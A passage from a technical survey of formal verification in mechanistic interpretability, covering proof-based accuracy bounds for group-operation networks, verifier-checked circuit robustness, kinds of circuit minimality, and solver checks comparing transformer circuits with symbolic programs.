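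Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that two earlier teams, Chughtai's and Stander's, had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai's team treated the step in which ReLUs multiply matrices as a black box. Stander's team gave conditions that many different weights would satisfy, including some that would make the network perform badly.

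The missing structure is a set $B$ of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which every permutation merely reorders. There is one neuron, or one group of neurons, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. Together they compute

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b'\; \mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b - b')\big]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the inputs, $z$ is a candidate answer, $\rho$ turns a permutation into its 4-by-4 matrix, and $a$ is a fixed vector. The inputs appear only in the combination $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$, which leaves everything in place exactly when $z$ is the right answer. Changing the inputs therefore just hands the same 120 scores to different candidates. If the formula gives the right answer for one pair of inputs, it does so for all 14,400.

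This makes a short proof possible. The program builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly, checks it on one input, and calculates how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealised ones. Suppose the idealised network scores the right answer 8 points above any other. If the bound on the difference between the two networks is 3, the real network must also be right. If the bound is 9, the program can't count that input as proven correct, though the real network may well be right.

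Wu and colleagues applied three such programs to 100 trained networks.

| Basis of the proof | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The bound averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of those networks did depart from the explanation. In some, the vector $a$ differed between neurons, and in others, some of the 25 pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average bound was 91.7 per cent. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers identified the faults by examining networks with poor bounds, but doing so did show them something they hadn't understood.

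The new account also explains why networks learn one kind of 4-by-4 matrix much more often than another, although it wasn't designed to. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common kind and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

The zero bound for cosets is weaker evidence than the high bounds, because the informal explanation had to be translated into a program, and that program may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Wu and colleagues accept that a poor bound doesn't refute an explanation, and that the coset account contains real observations. They also found that causal experiments can appear to support a wrong explanation. When they repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be right, the effects were in the same direction as before. The successful interventions were therefore only weak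 evidence for the coset account, although a failed intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation.

### Circuits that hold over a whole region

All these proofs needed a person to work out the mechanism first. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead have a program search for a circuit and prove that it matches the full network. Their proofs cover continuous regions of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most 0.01 in each pixel.

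They rely on a neural-network verifier, a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of an unwanted output. It tries to prove that no input in the region leads to that output, or to find one that does. It can also run out of time. Verifiers normally check one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network $G$ and the circuit $C$ into a single larger one and ask whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. This gives them two kinds of guarantee:

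- Input robustness. The circuit and the full network receive the same input $z$, and the parts outside the circuit, $\bar{C}$, have fixed values $\alpha$, such as zero. The verifier has to show that $\|f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$ for every $z$ in the region.

- Patching robustness. The circuit's input $x$ stays fixed, and the parts outside the circuit take whatever values they have when the full network runs on some other input $z$. The verifier has to show that the difference stays within $\delta$ for every $z$ in the region. This is resample ablation with every possible sample.

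The search starts from the full network and tries removing the parts one at a time, leaving each part out if the guarantee still holds without it. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a search that checks the difference only on the original images. They used three images of the same class for each circuit, or three runway images for TaxiNet, a small network that helps steer an aircraft on the ground. In the table, "parts" are neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the others.

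| Task | Parts in the network | Parts kept: sampling | Parts kept: proof | Sampled circuits that are robust | Time per circuit: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second in every case. All the circuits from the other search were robust because that search kept only circuits that passed this test. Robustness required surprisingly few extra parts. The searches for patching robustness gave similar results and took about 90 minutes per circuit for the photographs.

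However, the comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage. The sampling search used only three images and none from the region around them, so a search that also tried altered images might do much better. The result also depends on what counts as a match. For digits, only 19 per cent of the sampled circuits kept the right class's score within 2 of the full network's. When the requirement was to keep at least half of the original lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent passed.

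The guarantees are also narrow. Proving that a circuit works for three pictures of a 7 doesn't guarantee that it works for other 7s. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the proven circuit for digits grew to an average of 29 of the 31 neurons, which is too many to usefully call it a circuit. Ladner and Althoff ran into a similar limit when they certified simplified copies of language models one layer at a time.

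### Four meanings of "smallest"

The same work clarifies what it means for a circuit to have no superfluous parts. In one of its examples, six components feed an output that combines them with XOR. The inputs are two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the components are

$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2, \qquad v_6 = 0$$

Equal values cancel under XOR, so the full network outputs $x_2$.

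| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

The locally minimal circuit shows why checking parts one at a time isn't enough. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which works. The last two circuits share no parts and both are right on every input, so even perfect faithfulness and subset-minimality together don't identify a single mechanism.

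Removing parts one by one reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when a circuit has both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region could also be produced by a single input in that region. The last condition is hard to meet in a network with several layers. For example, if a second-layer neuron copies a first-layer neuron, a mixture can give the two neurons different values, but no single input can.

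### A solver that returns counterexamples

A guarantee that a circuit matches its network doesn't identify the algorithm they share. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares circuits with short symbolic programs. It uses a solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, to look for an input in a stated domain on which the circuit and the program disagree. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two are equivalent on that domain. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample.

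In the first of Somani's three settings, the solver works on the circuit itself. A transformer with about 8,000 parameters learned to close quotation marks and brackets, with 128 possible inputs for each task. The circuits had three and six edges. The solver confirmed that they always matched the reference program, gave the same output after irrelevant changes to the text, needed every edge for at least one input, and gave the same output after small changes to the final state of the residual stream. When Somani retrained the same design, the solver could no longer decide the last property for half of the inputs. A rescaling step caused this, and removing that step from the model fixed the problem.

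The second setting is for circuits too complicated for the solver. Somani trains a small network to imitate the circuit's behaviour and compares the program with the imitation. One program for the quotation-mark circuit of Gao's team agreed with every example used to fit or select it, but the solver found an input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, on which the circuit chose a single mark and the program a double one. A program for the bracket circuit passed the same check. Both results concern the imitation, so they apply to the circuit only as far as the imitation is exact.

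In the third setting, Somani changes the model so that it contains the program. He had first searched for ordinary circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 small, and they kept failing on new prompts. One bracket circuit got all its development examples right and 247 of 256 new ones. A later one got 255 of 256. The first to pass a new test perfectly contained all 144 attention heads. He therefore removed the rescaling steps, replaced two attention heads with symbolic rules for where to attend, froze everything else, and trained only the weights that carry information into and out of those two heads. The final circuit for quotation marks has three edges and needs just one of the two:

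1. The first MLP layer processes the encoding of each token.
2. The symbolic head selects a position and copies information from it.
3. The result raises the score of a single or a double mark.

This circuit gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in the stated domain. Removing any one of its edges made it wrong on 640 of them, which is every prompt that calls for one of the two marks. The checks took 67 seconds.

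Running 1,280 prompts doesn't require a solver, as Somani acknowledges. One thing the proof adds is a guarantee against continuous changes. If the right answer leads by a margin $m$, and $u$ and $u'$ are the vectors that turn the final state into the scores of the two answers, the answer survives any change of less than

$$\frac{m}{\sum_i |u_i - u'_i|}$$

in each entry of that state. With a margin of 3 and a sum of 200 (invented numbers), this is 0.015. The smallest value over the 1,280 prompts was also about 0.015. But such a change comes after the circuit has done its work, and only one linear step remains. The guarantee therefore avoids the growth of errors through several layers instead of controlling it.

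It is also unclear how much the altered model relies on the verified circuit. Before Somani installed any programs, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with both of the heads he later replaced switched off. His training method can't create new routes around the program, but it leaves in place the one the model used here. Somani claims only that the constructed circuit has the stated properties on the stated prompts, not that the original model worked this way.

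### What a proof leaves open

The network from the causal scrubbing example, which computes $a$ AND $b$ from $N_1 = a \text{ XOR } b$ and $N_2 = b$, would pass most of these checks, even though the claim that $N_1$ carries $a$ is false. A solver could also refute that claim, because "carries $a$" has an exact meaning. The input (0, 1) is a counterexample, since $N_1$ is 1 and $a$ is 0. Nobody can write down an equally exact condition for "this neuron detects wheels". To prove anything about that label, researchers would first have to define a wheel in terms of pixels, and the proof would be about their definition.

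A high bound on accuracy also doesn't directly certify the explanation used to derive it, because Wu and colleagues require their program to give a valid bound whatever explanation it receives. The evidence comes from getting a tight bound with little computation, which is difficult unless the network really has the regularity that the proof uses. But a real regularity in the weights can be described wrongly, and a proof may omit the step that someone wants explained. For example, Gross and colleagues never found a way to verify with little computation that their attention head copies the numbers it attends to. Their proofs multiply out the matrices and check the resulting table, which establishes that the head copies most numbers correctly but doesn't explain how the separate matrices produce this copying.
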